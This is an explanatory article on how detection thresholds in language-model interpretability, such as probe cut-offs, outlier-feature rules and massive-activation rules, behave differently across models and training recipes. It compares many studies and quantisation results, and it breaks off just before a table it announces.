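# Calibrating detection thresholds separately for each AI model

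## Detection thresholds and why they depend on the model

A large language model is a neural network that uses a long series of additions and multiplications to predict the words that follow a piece of text. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside such a network to find out what it has learned and how it arrives at its output. These numbers are continuous, but the reported findings are often yes-or-no, such as whether a layer encodes grammar or an answer is a lie. To get a yes-or-no answer, researchers choose a cut-off, called the detection threshold, and declare the property present wherever the measurement reaches it. Many studies apply one cut-off to several models and compare the results, which only makes sense if the cut-off means the same thing in each model.

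### What there is to measure

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network gives each token a vector, which is just a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which transforms each token's vector separately. In the standard design that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe, neither module replaces the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it on:

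h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The length of the vector is the model's width, and the number of layers is its depth. BERT-base, a small model from 2018 still used in many experiments, has a width of 768 and a depth of 12, while Llama 3 8B has a width of 4,096 and a depth of 32. Activations are the values the network computes for a particular input, while its weights stay the same across inputs. For each token, Llama 3 8B computes about 131,000 activations (32 × 4,096) in the residual stream alone.

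The most common tool for interpreting activations is the linear probe. A researcher collects the activations h at one layer for a set of labelled inputs, such as true and false statements, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for one label and low for the other. If the probe also does well on inputs it was not fitted to, then the layer holds the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses the information.

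### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A score, such as w·h + b, is the number a detector gives to an input, a neuron, a layer or a pair of models before anyone applies a cut-off. A case is positive if the thing the detector is meant to find is present, and negative otherwise. The null distribution is the distribution of scores for negative cases.

A threshold's false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that score at or above it, and its true-positive rate is the share of positive cases that do. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. The operating point is the pair of rates at the threshold in use.

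AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance without setting a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Gneiting and Vogel (2018) point out in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* that AUROC stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the score, such as doubling every score or adding 50 to it.

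### One threshold in two models

Suppose a detector's scores on negative cases from model A follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of them. For model B, the scores on negative cases are also normal, but with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.3. The same threshold is (2.326 − 0.5) / 1.3 = 1.40 standard deviations above that mean, so it flags about 8% of model B's negatives.

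Now put the positives three standard deviations above the negatives in both models, with the same spread as the negatives. Their mean is 3 in model A and 0.5 + 3 × 1.3 = 4.4 in model B. The difference between a random positive and a random negative is itself normally distributed, which gives the formula

AUROC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₀² + σ₁²) ),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the means of the positives and negatives, σ₁ and σ₀ their standard deviations, and Φ(x) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For model A this is Φ(3/√2), and for model B it is Φ(3.9/(1.3√2)), which is the same number: 0.983.

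| | Threshold | Negatives flagged | Positives flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.326 | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Model B, threshold from A | 2.326 | 8% | 94% | 0.983 |
| Model B, own threshold | 3.524 | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |

AUROC is the same in both models because every score in model B is 0.5 plus 1.3 times a score in model A, which preserves the ranking. The threshold does not transfer, however, because the same change alters how many scores exceed it. Given 10,000 inputs in each model, of which 100 are positive, the shared threshold flags about 174 in model A and about 887 in model B. A reader who saw only those totals would wrongly conclude that positives are five times as common in model B.

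Real score distributions are less tidy, and ranking can get worse too. If the positives in model B had stayed at a mean of 3 while everything else changed as above, AUROC would have dropped to 0.91. But *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports that ranking mostly held up while thresholds did not, even within a single one-billion-parameter model when only the kind of text changed. The experiment fitted a direction in the activations and a threshold on each of 20 text domains, then tested each pair on the other 19, for 380 combinations. AUROC was at least 0.79 in every combination and on average nearly matched its value on the original domain. Thresholds set to a 5% false-positive rate on the original domain gave a median rate of 7% on the others, but 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile of combinations.

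A wider spread of scores among negatives is enough to raise the false positive rate, even if their average stays the same. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a paper on detecting a hidden statistical signature in a model's text, set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate using unmarked text from the original model, whose scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9. Scores for human text, text from a different model family and text from a fine-tuned copy also centred near zero, but their standard deviations were 1.0 to 1.3. If the scores were normally distributed, those spreads would give false positive rates of 1.8% to 5.4%. The measured rates were 1.8% to 4.7%.

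### Three kinds of bar

Interpretability papers use cut-offs on quite different quantities, and a change of model disturbs them in different ways.

Under *a cut-off on activation size*, something counts as present when an activation is large enough. A widely used rule for "massive activations" requires an absolute value above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same token's vector. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to models whose largest activations ranged from the low hundreds to almost 700,000.

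Most current models normalise the residual stream before each module uses it, which means dividing the vector by its own typical size. If every token's starting vector and every module's output were doubled, the whole residual stream would double, but the normalised inputs to the modules would stay the same, and so would the model's answers. An activation of 60 would become 120 and cross the threshold of 100, even though the model's computation had not changed. The ratio to the median would stay the same under this rescaling, though it can still differ between models for other reasons.

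Under a threshold on probe accuracy, a layer counts as encoding a property when a probe classifies, say, 90% of cases correctly. How strong this evidence is depends on the baseline, which is the accuracy a probe would reach if the model had learned nothing about the property. If 90% of examples have the same label, always guessing that label meets the threshold. The baseline on training examples also depends on the model's width, because a linear probe has one weight per dimension. Given 2,000 randomly labelled training examples, a probe at width 4,096 can generally fit all of them, while a probe at width 768 almost certainly can't. Testing the probe on new examples removes the advantage of memorising, but it doesn't reduce the baseline to guessing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews with better-than-trivial accuracy from a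 BERT with random weights.

*A significance level* is a bar on a probability. The researcher computes a p-value, the chance of a score at least as high as the observed one if the thing being tested for were absent, and reports a finding when the p-value is 5% or lower. The null distribution may come from a formula or from a permutation test, which shuffles the labels and recomputes the score many times. Unlike the other two bars, this one can adapt to the model. A level of 1% corresponds to a score of 2.326 in model A above and 3.524 in model B, if the researcher builds model B's null distribution from model B.

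Even so, testing every layer at a fixed significance level produces more false findings in models with more layers. At 5%, the average is 0.6 in a 12-layer model with nothing to find and 4 in an 80-layer one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 brain-scanning study that found regions of a dead salmon's brain that appeared to respond to human emotions when the analysis did not correct for multiple tests. The paper repeats the exercise on the randomised BERT, again deliberately omitting the correction. It correlates components of the model's activations with the sentiment of 300 sentences, and several components pass p < 0.05.

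### Where the differences come from

Several ordinary design decisions change the distribution of activations, and with it the scores that a detector computes from them.

- **Width.** *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) tracked models of widths 128 to 4,096 during training and found that the size of the attention and MLP outputs grew with a different offset at each width, which the paper puts down to the arbitrary overall scale that normalisation permits.
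- **Depth.** Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained models with 12 to 32 layers and otherwise identical architecture, and the variance of the last layer's activations grew substantially with the number of layers.
- **Normalisation.** According to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, the variance of the residual stream stays roughly constant with depth if normalisation comes after each addition, grows exponentially in trained models if it comes only before each module, and grows about linearly if it comes on both sides of the module.
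- **Training recipe.** Muhtar and colleagues also found lower output variance under stronger weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero.
- **Post-training.** Tuning a finished model to follow instructions lowered the largest activation in Qwen2.5-32B by a factor of 1.4 and left that of Qwen2.5-1.5B unchanged, in the measurements of Chen and colleagues.

Models in the same family share many of these choices, so a threshold might at least carry over within a family. *HoReN* (2026), which gives some support for this, describes a method for correcting a model's knowledge in which a stored correction takes effect when a new input matches it closely enough. The best matching threshold, chosen once per model, was around 0.85 for models derived from Llama and around 0.55 for those derived from Qwen, with little variation within each group.

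### The case for a shared bar

A single cut-off has the advantage of simplicity. Anyone can apply "above 100" to a new model without assembling negative cases or running a few hundred shuffles, and anyone can check the result.

It also can't be tuned to give the wanted answer. In model B above, moving the threshold from 2.3 to 3.5 takes the share of flagged negatives from 8% to 1%, and a researcher who is free to choose afterwards can choose the more publishable figure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recalls that psychology went through a crisis in which questionable research practices of this general kind produced widespread false positives, and that one response was to register the analysis before seeing the data. A bar inherited from an earlier paper does some of the same work for free. (So does a rule for computing the bar, if the researcher fixes the rule in advance.)

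If all models share one threshold, counts of the neurons that exceed it at least appear comparable, such as four in model A and forty in model B. Some per-model thresholds make the comparison meaningless. If a researcher defines an outlier as anything in the top 1% of a model's own activations, every model has 1% outliers by construction. In other cases, the absolute value itself matters. The usual 16-bit floating-point format can't hold a number above 65,504, so an activation of 70,000 overflows it in any model.

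A shared threshold sometimes works across models. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) sorts mismatches in models' step-by-step reasoning into types, using a cut-off of 0.3 throughout. On Gemma 3 12B, which was not among the nine models in the main analysis, all the detectors still fired, and the most common type made up 58.1% of mismatches, compared with 58.0% overall. But on the larger Gemma 3 27B, the detectors collapsed under the same cut-off. The paper treats this as a peculiarity of that model, which may be right, but only testing the model could have revealed it.

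A more common defence is to vary the threshold and show that the conclusions don't change. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) scored the behaviour of 11 models and moved the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 for all of them together. The order of the models barely changed, with rank correlations above 0.95 between any two settings. This is good evidence that the choice of 0.3 did not produce the ranking, but much weaker evidence that one value suits all 11 models, because moving the threshold for every model together leaves any offset between them in place. Models A and B pass the same check because model B comes out worse at both thresholds: a threshold of 2 flags 2.3% of model A's negatives and 12.4% of model B's, and a threshold of 3 flags 0.1% and 2.7%.

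## Outlier features: a cut-off of 6 applied to models trained differently

One of the best-known cut-offs on activation size came from work on quantisation, which reduces the memory large models need by storing each number in fewer bits. The simplest 8-bit version scales a vector so that its largest absolute value becomes 127, then rounds every entry to a whole number. If the largest value is 3.5, neighbouring levels are 0.028 apart. A single entry of 60 widens that gap to 0.47, which leaves only 15 levels for everything between −3.5 and 3.5.

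In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that large language models have a handful of dimensions (fixed positions in the vector) with unusually large values, like that 60, and called them outlier features. They count a dimension as an outlier if its absolute value reaches 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. The 6.0 is a raw magnitude, not a number of standard deviations, and applies to the vectors that enter the attention module's weight matrices and the first matrix of the MLP.

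### Where the three numbers came from

The cut-off of 6.0 came from the paper's quantisation method, which keeps every dimension that reaches the cut-off in 16 bits and converts the other 99.9% of values to 8 bits. At this setting, the quantised models predicted text about as well as the originals. The researchers chose the two percentages so that the rule would pick out exactly one dimension in the smallest model, the smallest GPT-2. That dimension affects 25% of layers and 6% of positions, exactly matching the two limits.

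The cut-off of 6 fits the ten models studied: four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, five models that Meta trained with its Fairseq software, and GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI. Ordinary dimensions in these models usually stayed between −3.5 and 3.5, well below 6. How far the outliers exceeded 6 varied a lot by model family. The most common outlier had a median size of 6 to 9 in the GPT-2 models and 16 to 58 in the Fairseq models. A cut-off of 10 would have discarded most of the GPT-2 values but kept most of the Fairseq ones.

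### The jump at 6.7 billion parameters

Dettmers and colleagues reported that between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose suddenly from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. The paper's table, however, gives 62% and 28% for the smaller model. They linked this sudden rise to the failure of ordinary 8-bit quantisation, which begins at about the same size in Meta's OPT models.

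However, the 6-billion model is GPT-J and the 6.7-billion model is from Meta's Fairseq series, so they differ in family as well as size. The next model down in the Fairseq series has 2.7 billion parameters, so the rise could occur anywhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion. The table below gives the whole series. Its last column shows how much perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) increases after 8-bit quantisation with a separate scale for each token's vector and each column of weights.

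| Fairseq model | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Positions affected | Median outlier size | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2 | 25% | 22% | 23 | 40% |
| 1.3B | 4 | 64% | 47% | 21 | 6% |
| 2.7B | 5 | 52% | 18% | 16 | 4% |
| 6.7B | 6 | 100% | 75% | 40 | 6% |
| 13B | 7 | 100% | 73% | 58 | 32% |

The outliers do spread at 6.7 billion parameters, but the damage doesn't increase with them. The smallest model loses the most, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model loses about as much as the 1.3-billion one.

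Dettmers and colleagues also questioned the suddenness themselves. When they plotted the same data against perplexity instead of size, the change looked gradual, and they concluded that size is only one of several things that matter. The number of outlier dimensions supports them: it goes from 1 to 7 as perplexity falls from 33.5 to 12.5 and never drops on the way. The share of affected layers supports them less well, since it still goes from 62% to 100% between perplexities of 13.8 and 13.3. (A fixed bar can also make a smooth trend look abrupt.)

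### A count of zero

If outliers come with size, every large model should have them. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, had reason to doubt this, because the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM survived quantisation much better than the similarly large OPT-175B. Working at the AI company Cohere, they kept one architecture fixed and trained it from scratch many times, changing four settings:

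- weight decay of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1;
- gradient clipping, which caps the size of a training update, either on or off;
- dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, at rates from 0 to 0.8;
- the 16-bit number format, either fp16 or bf16, which covers a wider range of magnitudes with less precision.

They trained these variants at 6 billion parameters for up to 75,000 steps. The best recipe combined high weight decay, clipping, no dropout and bf16, and they used it to fully train models of 410 million, 6 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. They tested each model on eight tasks before and after converting both weights and activations to 8 bits.

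The 6.0 rule gave no outlier dimensions in any 6-billion-parameter variant or any fully trained model. After writing to the researchers who proposed the rule, Ahmadian and colleagues recalibrated it as the original paper had, by searching for the lowest cut-off that left exactly one outlier in their smallest model. This gave 4.2. They also tried an adaptive cut-off, the mean plus four standard deviations of each token's vector. The table shows the results for five of the models. The losses for the two fully trained models are calculated from the paper's task scores using its own formula.

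| Model | 8-bit loss | Outliers at 6.0 | Outliers at 4.2 | Outliers at mean + 4 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6B variant, weight decay 0.1, no clipping | 0.09% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 6B variant, weight decay 0.001, no clipping | 1.36% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 6B variant, fp16, weight decay 0.01 | 1.73% | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 410M, fully trained | 0.8% | 0 | 1 | 55 |
| 6B, fully trained | 0.6% | 0 | 0 | 7 |

At 4.2, all the other variants had zero outliers as well. Under the adaptive rule they had between zero and two.

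### Absent or missed?

These models may have no outlier features, or they may have some that are smaller than 6. The second is a serious possibility because the scale of these activations is as arbitrary as that of the residual stream. A normalisation layer ends by multiplying each dimension by a learned gain and, in some designs, adding a learned constant. If we halve all the gains and constants and double the weights that come next, the model computes exactly the same thing, but an activation of 8 becomes 4 and is no longer counted.

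Gains differ between models. Ahmadian and colleagues noticed that every gain in OPT-6B is exactly 1. In the layer they show, the standard deviation of activations was 1.8 times as large in OPT-6B as in their own 6-billion-parameter Cohere model. With that difference taken into account, a cut-off of 6.0 in OPT-6B would correspond to about 3.3 in the Cohere model, so even 4.2 may be somewhat high.

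Quantisation loss is a useful check here because this kind of rescaling doesn't affect it. The 8-bit method divides by the largest value, so halving every value also halves the rounding errors.

The check suggests that the fully trained models have no outlier features, or at least no harmful ones. The paper's introduction gives the loss at 52 billion parameters as 0.24% in one place and 0.26% in another, while its results section reports a gain of 0.08 points. All of these changes are negligible next to OPT-66B's loss of about 42% on three of the tasks. A model with outliers like those in the larger Fairseq models would be very unlikely to lose so little.

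For the fp16 variant with weight decay of 0.01, the count of zero was wrong, because the 6.0 cut-off missed a systematic pattern of smaller outliers. At a cut-off of 4.2, this variant had six outlier dimensions, which affected 66% of layers and 68% of token positions. That is at least as widespread as in GPT-J, which also had six. The variant also had the largest loss that the paper reports.

The outlier count didn't predict the loss well under any cut-off, and Ahmadian and colleagues reached the same conclusion. The two variants without clipping have identical counts under all three rules, but one has fifteen times the loss of the other. The two fully trained models have 55 and 7 outliers under the adaptive rule but nearly the same loss. Small differences in loss mean little, since one of the eight tasks has only 100 questions, and a single answer there shifts the average by almost 0.2%.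 The fp16 variant did differ from its bf16 counterpart in the rounding error itself, which was 6.9 times larger in the layer Ahmadian and colleagues examined.

### Fixed and adaptive cut-offs

The adaptive rule solves the problem of scale, since halving every activation also halves the standard deviation. But a dimension it flags can stand out from its neighbours and still barely affect 8-bit rounding. With a dimension four standard deviations out, for example, the rounding levels are only 0.03 standard deviations apart. The seven dimensions in the fully trained 6-billion model may well be real outliers that do no harm.

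Each outlier also raises the cut-off that the others have to exceed. In a vector of 4,096 values with a standard deviation of 1, the cut-off is about 4. Setting six of the values to ±40 increases the standard deviation to 1.83 and the cut-off to about 7.3, so a seventh dimension with a value of 6 no longer counts as an outlier.

An adaptive rule also needs to be checked on each model. *BERT Busters* (2021), an earlier study of outliers in the weights of normalisation layers, counted a dimension as an outlier if it lay three standard deviations from the mean in at least half the layers. This rule worked for four of six models, but the paper lowered the requirement to a third of the layers for BERT-large and the distance to two standard deviations for RoBERTa.

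Another option is to drop the cut-off. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, computed the root-mean-square activation s of each dimension over many tokens and then the kurtosis,

kurtosis = mean(s⁴) / (mean(s²))².

Kurtosis equals 1 if all dimensions are equally active and approaches the width of the model if one dimension dominates. Rescaling the activations doesn't change it. In the 125-million-parameter models, kurtosis separated those that 8-bit quantisation harmed badly from those it harmed little. The standard design trained with the usual optimiser had values of 26 to 61, and quantisation raised its perplexity from about 15 or 16 to between 59 and 216. A design without the usual normalisation layers had values of at most 12, and its perplexity rose by at most 0.73. Within the first group, however, higher kurtosis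 didn't always mean more harm. The model with a kurtosis of 44 had the highest perplexity after quantisation, and the model with a kurtosis of 61 had the lowest.

### Testing a cut-off by its effect on behaviour

A small loss from quantisation is evidence that a model's activations are harmless, but not that it has no outliers. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimisers, the algorithms that turn errors into weight updates. They trained all the models of a given size to the same prediction loss and then quantised them to 4 bits. Neither kurtosis nor the ratio of the largest to the median activation predicted the damage. At 760 million parameters, the optimiser Shampoo gave the highest ratio but also the best accuracy after quantisation, 59%, while Muon gave a low ratio and 50% accuracy. The researchers'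 explanation is that an outlier measure captures the error that one layer adds, whereas most of the final error comes from later layers amplifying earlier errors. Four bits is a much harsher test than eight, so this doesn't overturn the result at 52 billion parameters.

A more direct test is to remove the flagged dimensions. When Dettmers and colleagues set their outliers (seven dimensions at most) to zero, perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%. Removing seven random dimensions raised it by 0.1%. This is strong evidence that the 6.0 threshold picked out important dimensions in the models it came from. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) includes such a test in its definition of an outlier dimension, which must have large weights across layers and also do at least five times more damage to accuracy on a language task when disabled.

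The same test can compare cut-offs. In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) flagged weight channels in Llama 3.2 3B that lay more than 6, 4 or 2 standard deviations from the mean. They replaced the flagged channels with average values and, as a control, did the same to an equal number of random channels. The model's original perplexity was 7.83. Replacing flagged channels in the normalisation gains raised it to 8.3, 11.4 and 61.9 respectively, while the controls stayed at or below 8.04. In the attention module's query, key and value weights, however, replacing the channels flagged at a cut-off of 2 did less damage than replacing random ones, with perplexities of 11.0 and 14.0. The same adaptive cut-off can therefore identify important channels in one part of a model but fail to do so in another.

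### Normalisation layers and optimisers

Later work mostly agrees with Ahmadian and colleagues that training choices matter more than size. A study by He and colleagues traces extreme outliers to the combination of normalisation layers and optimisers such as Adam, which give each weight its own step size. They tested this in models with 7 billion parameters, just above the supposed threshold. The standard design reached a kurtosis of over 600, while their design without the usual normalisation layers stayed below 10 and learned equally well. In smaller models, an optimiser that first rotates its coordinates also greatly reduced outliers, even with normalisation layers in place.

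The effect of a setting can depend on the rest of the training recipe. Strong weight decay helped in the Cohere models, but *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) points to the opposite effect in models whose MLP multiplies two projections of its input together, as most current models do. In these models, long training with weight decay can align the two sets of projection weights, which makes large values even larger.

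Researchers disagree about whether outliers do anything useful. *S2D* (2026) calls their extreme size a preventable artefact of the optimiser. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that outliers control the scale of the other dimensions, because one huge value makes normalisation shrink the rest. In their 2-billion-parameter model, capping activations at 100 made training diverge. Replacing the normalisation layers cut the largest activation from 6,000 to 73 but made the model clearly worse. Adding an explicit rescaling mechanism reduced outliers and slightly improved the model, which suggests that rescaling is useful and outliers are only one way to achieve it.

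Their measurements also show that detection depends heavily on where the cut-off is applied. In Qwen3-Next, the largest activation in the residual stream is only 38.5, yet one dimension stands out on token after token. Models that use outliers in this way tend to have tiny gains on those dimensions, in one example 0.006 against an average of about 1. At a width of 4,096, dividing by the root-mean-square leaves no value above 64 (the square root of the width), and a gain of 0.006 reduces that to at most about 0.38. The 6.0 rule would therefore miss the outlier at the input to the next module, however large it is in the residual stream.

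## Massive activations: one magnitude rule applied to 24 models

The 6.0 rule selects dimensions that are large at many tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes much larger values that occur in the residual stream at only a few tokens. Each massive activation is a single number in one dimension of one token's vector. In LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, the 6.0 rule selected 10 and 25 dimensions respectively, none of which had massive activations.

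### The rule and the models behind it

Sun and colleagues call an activation massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is "at least or around" 1,000 times the median of the hidden state, which in their notation means the vectors of all tokens at that layer. Chen and colleagues, who later applied the rule to 24 newer models, take the median over the same token's vector instead. The choice of median matters for one of the 24 models.

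Sun and colleagues illustrated the rule with LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B. In LLaMA2-13B, the two largest activations are 1,264 and 781 and the next is 51, so any cut-off between 51 and 781 gives the same count. In Mixtral-8x7B, the ten largest activations fall gradually from 7,100 to 183, so the count depends on the exact cut-off. The paper covers 25 language models, from GPT-2 to LLaMA3-70B, and Sun and colleagues call their definition "loose but broad".

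In LLaMA2-7B, an input typically has four massive activations, two at the first token and two at the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly change from one text to another. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity became infinite and average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm, and neither did replacing the massive ones with their average values. Sun and colleagues concluded that the model uses them as constants, and linked these constants to attention. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. It tends to go to the tokens with massive activations, which researchers call attention sinks.

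### The survey

The 24 models come from eight families: Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-VL (which also accepts images), Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, four training stages of Ling-mini, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Chen and colleagues ran each of them on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, reference works and text in Chinese and other languages. They recorded activations in six places:

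- the token embeddings;
- the residual stream after each layer;
- the outputs of the attention modules;
- the outputs of the MLPs;
- the gate values inside the MLPs;
- the output of the final normalisation layer.

The largest activation was in the residual stream in 22 of the 24 models.

A maximum over millions of tokens could come from one unusual text, so the researchers repeated the measurement on four models with random subsets of 1,000 and 2,000 texts, five times each. The standard deviation of the peak was at most 10.1% of its mean with 1,000 texts and 8.2% with 2,000. This is precise enough to compare the models, whose peaks range from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B-it.

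In 20 of the 24 models, at least one activation in some layer meets both conditions of the rule. The table shows 11 of these 20 models, with ratios calculated from the paper's rounded values.

| Model | Largest activation listed | Median for that token | Ratio | Result in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 | pass |
| Gemma-2-27B | 157,696 | 122 | 1,290 | pass |
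| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,240 | pass |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,630 | pass |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 573 | fail |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,992 | 50.5 | 59 | pass |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | 2,620 | pass |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 | fail |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 167 | 0.225 | 742 | pass |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.719 | 184 | fail |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 2.20 | 55 | fail |

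Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B pass even though their listed ratios are below 1,000. The qualifying activation may belong to a different token from the one listed. Only 18 models would pass based on the listed values alone.

### Why four models fail

According to Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B fails because the other values in the same token's vector are also large, so its huge peak doesn't stand out enough. They argue that the three Qwen3.5 models fail because their overall activation scale is low.

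The second explanation doesn't fit the numbers well. A low overall scale could keep a model below 100, but it leaves the ratio to the median unchanged. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both exceed 100 and fail only on the ratio. Their medians are also no lower than those of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which pass. So it is only the peaks that are unusually small. (Qwen3.5-0.8B may fail on size as well, since its 122 comes from the final normalisation layer and the rule applies to the residual stream.)

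One possible reason for the small peaks is a change to the attention module. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), a paper from the Qwen team, Qiu, Wang and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. A gate near 0 lets a head contribute almost nothing without relying on an attention sink. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), the largest activation was 378 in a version of the small model Pythia-410M with a gate and 17,536 in a version without one. Chen and colleagues don't claim to know the cause of the differences they measured.

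Whether Qwen2.5-1.5B fails depends on which median is used. The 13.9 in the table is the median for a single token. The same paper lists 1.37 as the level that the top 10% of activations reach, which must include other tokens because it is so far below 13.9. The median over all tokens is therefore below 1.37, and the peak is at least 5,800 times that median. Under Sun and colleagues' original definition, this model would apparently pass easily.

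*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) changes the rule for models that generate video. A dimension's peak must be more than three standard deviations above the average peak and more than 50 times the mean. A peak of 45 in the video model Wan2.1-1.3B counts as massive under this rule but would fail both parts of the original.

### Passing the rule and being hard to quantise

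Chen and colleagues point out that some models that fail the magnitude rule are the easiest to quantise, and some that pass are the hardest. They converted the activations of eight models to 8 bits at the layer with the highest peak and measured the signal-to-noise ratio. A higher ratio means less rounding error, and at 10 decibels the error has a tenth of the signal's power. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which fails the rule, scored 29.1 decibels, while most models with medium or high peaks scored between 10 and 14.

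The reason is that the largest activation sets the gap between rounding levels, which here are shared by a whole layer. A peak of 122 puts the levels about 1 apart. Gemma-3-4B-it has a peak of 245,760, which puts them 1,935 apart and rounds every activation below about 968 in magnitude to zero. That is more than 99% of the activations in the layer listed for that model. Clipping the top 0.1% of values made the scores even worse, with most of these models at 0.2 to 0.4 decibels, presumably because the massive values account for most of the signal's power.

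A rule that detects troublesome activations should produce this pattern, although the paper presents it as a case where the rule and quantisation disagree. They disagree in the other cases. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails the rule, but its peak would put the rounding levels 63 apart in a layer where 99% of activations are below 3.72, so nearly all of them would round to zero. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also fail, and they scored well below Qwen3.5-0.8B. Among the models that pass, peaks differ by a factor of several hundred. The size of the peak is more informative for quantisation than whether the model passes, though Chen and colleagues tested only one layer per model and didn't measure the effect on the text the models produce.

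### Size, architecture and training

A model's size is a poor predictor of its peak activation unless the family is also known. Among the survey's three 27-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-27B peaks at about 1,850 across all layers, Gemma-2-27B at 157,696 and Gemma-3-27B-it at 696,320. Newer models don't consistently have higher or lower peaks. At matched sizes, peaks rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell sharply in Qwen3.5, while they rose from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.

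Size matters more within a family. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found that the largest activations grow with model size in Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. This is compatible with the survey by Chen and colleagues, where peaks also grow with size in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3, although Gemma-2-9B has a lower peak than Gemma-2-2B. Chen and colleagues take the single largest value anywhere, while Fahradyan and colleagues add up the three largest values in each token's vector and average over tokens. Both measures rise with size, which makes the trend within families more convincing. A fixed cut-off of 100 therefore becomes easier to reach as a family's models get larger.

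The survey also compares models that differ mainly in one respect.

- **Mixture-of-experts against dense.** A mixture-of-experts model splits its MLPs into many parts and uses only a few for each token, while a dense model uses everything. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, has a peak 23.4 times lower than the dense Qwen3-32B. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has a peak 14.0 times lower than Qwen3.5-27B.
- **Base against instruction-tuned.** Besides the unchanged peak at 1.5 billion parameters and the fall by a factor of 1.4 at 32 billion, Qwen2.5 showed a negligible rise at 7 billion, from 13,248 to 13,312. Tuning mostly affected the late layers.
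- **Text-only against vision-language.** The versions of Qwen2.5 that accept images had peaks 1.6 times lower at 7 billion parameters and 1.4 times lower at 32 billion.
- **Earlier against later in training.** Ling-mini's peak rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion.

The mixture-of-experts difference is by far the largest, but it is based on two pairs from related families, and the paired models may also differ in other ways in their training. The difference doesn't hold for all mixture-of-experts models, since Mixtral-8x7B and gpt-oss-20b have peaks of 7,100 and 43,008. The effects of instruction tuning and further training are too small to change whether a typical model exceeds 100.

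### Whether massive activations do the same job in every model

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of removing massive activations in only two language models, both from the LLaMA2 family. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 18 models, using the same rule to decide which activations to remove. It found massive activations in every model except OLMo-2-7B. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for ten of the models.

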